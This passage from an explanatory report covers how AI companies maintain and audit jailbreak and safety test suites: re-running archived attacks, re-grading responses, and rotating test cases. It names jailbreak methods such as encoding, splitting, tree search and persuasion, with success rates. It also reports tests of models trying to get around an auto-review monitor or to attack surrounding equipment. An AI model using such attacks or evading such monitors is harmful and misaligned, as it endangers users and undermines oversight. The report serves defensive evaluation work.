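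AI models could write the live tasks, which would solve the problem of cost, but Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that this can become circular. If the model that writes the tests has the same blind spots as the model being tested, the tests will not reveal them, and each new round may focus further on weaknesses that both models can already identify. They recommend varying the models, training data and tools, but do not think this removes the bias completely.

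*Jailbreak Distillation* reports a partial check in which Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their set without the Llama models, and separately without the Gemma models. The set's success rate against other models from the missing family changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. This is good evidence against bias between model families, but it can't rule out a blind spot shared by all the models, which only attacks from people or real incidents would expose.

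### Replacements at OpenAI and Anthropic

The large laboratories already replace tests, for several reasons. In March 2026, OpenAI replaced a jailbreak test based on StrongREJECT with adaptive, multi-turn tests that use attacks from red-teaming exercises. By September, it had also dropped two prompt injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because they were saturated.

A security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face led OpenAI to build another test. Difficult tasks from the hacking benchmark ExploitGym had played a central part in the incident. OpenAI's test tempts a model to attack the surrounding equipment when its assigned task is too hard.

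OpenAI also removed two tests because of problems with their graders. Both measured whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. After GPT-5.4 did substantially worse on them than GPT-5, staff read the samples marked as monitor errors. In one test, the monitor had often flagged a model that openly used a planted hint, but the grader detected no effect of the hint on the final answer and counted the flag as a false alarm. In an update to the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI said it would leave both tests out of future cards until it had better versions.

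The explanation is credible, and OpenAI published the bad results along with it. Still, a company invites suspicion when it removes tests after its new model has done badly on them. It could avoid some of that suspicion by having an outsider confirm the fault in the grader, and by examining the samples on which the model did well as closely as those on which it did badly.

In June 2026, Anthropic substantially revised its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5, to keep up with changes in threats and attackers' behaviour. It could not compare Sonnet 5 with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on the new test, because it had withdrawn both models after a US government order and did not run the test on them. The chart shows "n/a" for both.

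### Costs, and the missing evidence

The pharmacy's audit is practical. At ten minutes a case, reading all 300 takes 50 hours. Running each of the ten weakened copies through all 300 cases ten times takes 30,000 test runs, which would cost a few hundred dollars at about a cent each. Making the copies and checking the graders will probably take longer than reading the cases or running the tests.

Careful review of complicated cases takes far more time. OpenAI's two audits involved at least 828 and 1,430 reviews by engineers. At an assumed half-hour per review, that is more than 1,100 hours of skilled work, not including repairs to the tasks.

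No published study shows that periodic audits reduce incidents. The evidence is indirect. Audits find many faulty cases, and faulty cases give wrong results. Better tests should lead to better decisions, but nobody has measured how much better, or whether quarterly audits do more good than annual ones.

A study could test whether audits reduce common incidents. Suppose companies have two incidents a year on average, and audits halve that. Researchers would need to follow about 24 companies with audits and 24 without for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For serious incidents that happen once in ten years per company, they would need about 470 companies in each group. Companies that audit would probably notice more of their own incidents, which might make audits appear harmful, so the researchers would have to count incidents from an outside source, such as customer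 complaints.

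## Re-running archived tests

When an engineer at the pharmacy reports that she has "re-run the old tests", she could mean three things. She may have tried last year's attacks on this year's assistant to check that old failures haven't returned. She may have tried this year's attacks on last year's assistant to compare the two versions fairly. Or she may have regraded last year's stored responses under this year's rules, without running either assistant.

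| Practice | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Old tests on the new system | Whether known failures have returned | Whether new attacks work |
| New tests on the old system | Which version does better on the same attacks | Whether either version is safe |
| New rules on stored responses | How far the rules alone move the score | How any system behaves today |

### Old jailbreaks on newer models

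Most old jailbreaks do badly against newer models. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-ran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, and success generally fell from older models to newer ones. Better safety training is probably the main reason, but some methods also did much worse than their inventors had reported because Huang and colleagues counted only complete answers to the original question as successes. Attacks failed on some small models only because those models couldn't follow the complicated instructions.

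*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that four existing attacks all scored zero against GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's filters blocked the prompts from two of those attacks before they reached the model.

The largest test of old jailbreak techniques comes from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, applied six fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces, to 7,826 harmful requests. Of the 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 against Claude Fable 5.

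Based on these figures alone, a company might reasonably delete its old jailbreaks, but Franco also tested two methods that generate new prompts. In tree search, an attacking model keeps revising its most promising attempts. In one-shot persuasion, the attacking model rewrites the request once, using ordinary persuasive techniques, and gets no feedback.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
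|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The persuasion test succeeded in 33 of 7,826 attempts against Fable 5. A team that dropped the test after that result would have missed 597 successes against the next version.

Fable 5.1 resisted tree search better than Fable 5 on child-safety requests, where the success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the attempts in the bottom row, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1, and an empty reply always counts as resistance. Among attempts that drew a reply, tree search succeeded at similar rates, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1, but persuasion still succeeded much less often against Fable 5 (0.69%) than against Fable 5.1 (9.50%).

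Some of that gap may come from the attacker. Franco tested Fable 5.1 last, months after the other two models, and used a newer attacking model. He argues that a stronger attacker would have helped both methods about equally, but persuasion's success rose about 18-fold and tree search's less than twofold. This argument isn't conclusive, because writing well may matter more when an attacker has only one try. Franco defends the direction of the change but not its size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but he hasn't done so.

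Anthropic documented a much smaller regression than the one in the pre-release variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that had nearly stopped refusing SecureBio's requests. Anthropic's comparison was also better controlled, because it ran Claude Sonnet 5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on the same current tests. Without a system prompt, the rate of harmful responses to harmful single messages rose by almost half, from 2.29% for Sonnet 4.6 to 3.35% for Sonnet 5. Anthropic traced most of the increase to conversations about illegal drugs, where harm-reduction advice sometimes included specific doses. With the claude.ai system prompt, Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6.

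### How retraining moves the weak points

A fix can disappear without anyone removing it, because training is partly random. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of this randomness. They started with 75 small models that had finished pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, and gave each the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They ran each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on each of the 150 resulting models.

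Of the prompts that broke one model at least 90% of the time, 75.0% also broke that model's twin at least 90% of the time, compared with 60.9% for a model from a new pretraining run on the same data. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of twin pairs, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs.

These percentages overstate the change, because a prompt that works 85% of the time on the second model falls below the cutoff. The 10% of prompts that worked best against one model worked 93% as often against a model from another pretraining run. So the old attacks mostly still worked, but their ranking by effectiveness changed.

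Chang and colleagues used models with only a billion parameters and didn't repair a jailbreak to see whether the repair survived retraining, so their evidence on lost fixes is indirect. It still suggests that a company should run its whole archive of tests when it moves to a newly pretrained model, even if the vendor describes the training as unchanged.

### A fall from 98% to 86%

Suppose model A scored 98% on last year's suite, and its replacement, model B, scores 86% on this year's. The team still has model A, so it runs A on the new suite, where A scores 80%. B therefore scores 6 points higher than A on the same tests, but a manager who saw only the first two scores would think that safety had fallen by 12 points.

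| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 80% |
| Model B | Not yet run | 86% |

On the same attacks, B is 6 points better than A. The apparent fall combines a harder suite with a better model:

$$86 - 98 = (80 - 98) + (86 - 80) = -18 + 6$$

If the new suite has 300 cases, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it only just counts as an improvement. Comparing the two models case by case gives more information. B might pass 30 cases that A failed and fail 12 that A passed. Someone should read those 12 whatever the totals are.

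The comparison would also be unfair if the team had built the new suite from attacks that beat A. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set for Astra shows how large this effect might be. OpenAI had told the attacking models to beat past GPT models, and on the set's prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused unsafe help 5.8% of the time and Astra 97.3%. It is fairer to compare Astra with the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which scored 85.8% and 73.8% on the same prompts, because the attackers apparently targeted none of the three.

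The team should also fill the empty cell by running the old suite on B. If B scores 91%, it has lost some old fixes even though it handles new attacks better than A, and the manager needs to know both.

OpenAI used the same method to measure hacking ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried about contamination, so it collected 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently and ran both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on them. Astra still turned far more of them into working attacks than Sol did. If OpenAI had run only Astra, a score below 100% could have meant either that the model had memorised the old flaws or that the new ones were harder.

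### Published scores that don't line up

In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from earlier cards that aren't repeated in its table "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones. OpenAI's comparison figures for an older model may also come from a later version than the one it launched, even though both versions have the same name.

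On 22 September 2026, OpenAI added results to the card from "slightly updated" versions of five alignment tests, including new scores for Astra on all five. One test measures whether a model tries to get around auto-review, a second model that can block risky commands. Astra never tried in either version. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 5% on the original test and 7.3% on the updated one.

The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 4.3% on the updated test, 3 points apart from Sol on the same version. Comparing Luna's score with Sol's original 5% would make the two models' behavior look almost the same.

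The MLCommons benchmark has also changed between versions. Maple and colleagues describe new methods in version 1.0 for choosing systems and prompts and for grading responses, so a change in the gap since version 0.5 wouldn't by itself show that models had become more or less safe. Running the old attacks on the new systems, with one grader for both versions, would help separate changes in the models from changes in the benchmark.

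Anthropic re-scored earlier models for the Sonnet 5 card and notes that the results may differ from those in older cards. Results for the withdrawn Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are missing only for the revised surveillance conversations. The card includes both models' results for conversations about child safety and self-harm.

Stored transcripts couldn't have filled the gap, because new conversations with a simulated user need a running model. The settings also differ slightly between models. Anthropic averages results with and without extended reasoning for Sonnet and Opus models where both are available, but reports only results with reasoning for Mythos and Fable models.

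### Grading stored responses again

Re-grading takes little work because nobody has to run the old system. Franco first used a panel of three judging models, one of which confirmed 99% to 100% of the responses it graded. He replaced that panel with a panel of five and used it to re-grade the apparent successes against all three Claude models. An attack counted as successful if at least four of the five judges confirmed it.

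Franco kept each judge's verdict, so he could also apply other rules for counting an attack as successful. If one judge's vote is enough, Opus 4.8 looks the weakest of the three models, with attacks succeeding 10.39% of the time, compared with 9.91% for Fable 5.1. If all five judges must agree, Fable 5.1 is clearly the weakest, at 4.11% compared with 1.37% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 has the lowest attack success rate under every rule, so a buyer can trust its lead more than the ranking of the other two.

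The choice of grader can matter even more than the voting rule. Huang and colleagues collected 330 responses to jailbreaks, leaving out obvious refusals, and labelled them by hand, judging 73 (22%) to be successful attacks. One published grading method found none of the 73, while another flagged about 305 of the 330 responses (92%). Some disagreement is reasonable because the methods define success differently. But a company that switched from one of these graders to the other between releases could report a large rise or fall in attack success even if its model's responses had not changed.

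Re-grading works only on what the team stored. Franco's panel saw only responses that an automatic scorer had flagged, so it could remove false successes but couldn't find real ones the scorer had missed. The pharmacy should store passes as well as failures. It should also report the old and new grades together, for the same reason it shows both sets of severity labels after relabelling.

### Frozen cases and changing cases

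The pharmacy already plans to keep 150 cases frozen, replace another 50 every quarter and report the two scores separately. Only the frozen score is comparable from one quarter to the next, because the other 50 attacks are different each time. To compare versions of the assistant on the new cases, the team must also run the previous version on them.

| Quarter | Frozen cases passed, of 150 | New cases passed, of 50 | Previous assistant on the same new cases | Combined score |
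|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 150 | 41 | Not run | 95.5% |
| Summer | 150 | 38 | 33 | 94.0% |
| Autumn | 147 | 42 | 40 | 94.5% |

In summer the score on new cases falls from 41 to 38, but the previous assistant passes only 33 of the summer cases. The attacks therefore seem to have become harder and the assistant better. In autumn the combined score rises although three old failures have returned. A manager who saw only the last column would draw the wrong conclusion both times. With 50 new cases, differences of two or five could be due to chance, so the team should look for a pattern over several quarters.

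The frozen part must include the attacks, the grader and the settings, and engineers must keep its cases out of the training data. If the grader turns out to be faulty, the team can fix it and re-grade every earlier quarter.

Teams freeze different parts of a test depending on what they want to compare. MLCommons can keep its plain harmful requests as a stable reference while it changes the jailbreaks. OpenAI keeps all of HealthBench, its test of health advice, which is now more than a year old. It believes HealthBench is approaching the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise. It recommends the newer HealthBench Professional for measuring progress but still reports both.

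### What the archive must hold

Old attacks alone aren't enough for any of these comparisons.

| What to keep | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Access to the old model, with its exact version | Nobody can run new tests on it |
| The grader, with its instructions and version | A change of grader looks like a change in the system |
| The settings, including system prompt, reasoning effort, tools and filters | Nobody can tell which layer stopped an attack |
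| The policy in force at the time | An old pass may have followed a rule that no longer applies |
| Complete responses and individual verdicts | Nobody can apply new rules to old results |

The pharmacy rents its model, so it can't keep a copy. When the vendor announces a retirement date, the team should run its newest cases on the old model before then and store the responses. It could also download an open-weight model and test it every quarter. That model won't be as good as the rented one, but it will never change, so a fall in its score must come from the tests, the grader, the settings or chance.

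Settings are easy to neglect because they seem too obvious to write down. OpenAI corrected Astra's published HealthBench scores after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation. For attacks that a program generates, such as Franco's, the archive should also include the program and the attacking model, because replaying last year's persuasive messages is a weaker test than generating new ones.

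Storing only the first lines of each response would save space but lose the most important evidence. In a small sample that Franco reviewed by hand, roughly a fifth of the confirmed successful attacks produced responses that opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing. One reply declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed the tactics as things "to recognise". A reviewer who saw only the opening would have marked it as a pass.

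An unsecured archive like this is dangerous because it contains working attacks and sometimes the harmful answers. Maple and colleagues recommend keeping configurations, timestamps, outputs, scoring records and attack materials in secure storage, where authorised auditors can examine them. The pharmacy should also replace any real customer's address with an invented one.

### How often to run a case that always passes

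Re-running attacks that haven't worked for two years adds little to computing costs. At a cent per run, running 300 cases ten times costs $30. Staff time costs more, because someone has to investigate each failure, including the false alarms.

A simple formula can guide the decision. Let $c$ be the cost of testing a case at one release, including its share of false alarms. Let $h$ be the chance that a given release brings the old failure back, and $L$ the loss for each release during which customers are exposed to it. If the team runs the case every $k$ releases, a returned failure stays in service for an average of $(k-1)/2$ releases before the next test. The total expected cost per release is lowest when

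$$\frac{c}{k} + \frac{hL(k-1)}{2} \quad \text{is smallest, so} \quad k = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{hL}}$$

Suppose a test costs 50 cents and the chance that the failure returns is 1%. For a rude joke that would cost the pharmacy $4 per release, $k$ is 5, so the team can run the case at every fifth release. For a leaked address that would cost $10,000, $k$ is 0.1, so the team should run the case at every release.

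The chance that an old failure will return is the hardest number to estimate. By the $3/n$ rule, 30 clean releases only rule out chances above about 10%. At 10%, the rude joke test should run at least every second release. A record of passes applies only to the kind of change the team has been making. Twenty passes after small edits to the system prompt are weak evidence of how a new model will behave. For example, Fable 5's strong resistance to persuasion didn't carry over to Fable 5.1.

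The pharmacy could turn this into a rule. High-severity cases run at every release. Once a low-severity case has passed 20 releases in a row, it moves to a pool from which a random fifth runs at each release. The whole archive runs whenever the model, the system prompt, the tools or the grader changes. If a case from the pool fails, it and all similar cases go back to running at every release.

Rotation is safer than running all the low-severity cases at every fifth release, because a release that loses one fix often loses several. If 100 cases are in rotation and a release brings back 10 of those failures, a random sample of 20 cases will include at least one of the 10 about 90% of the time.
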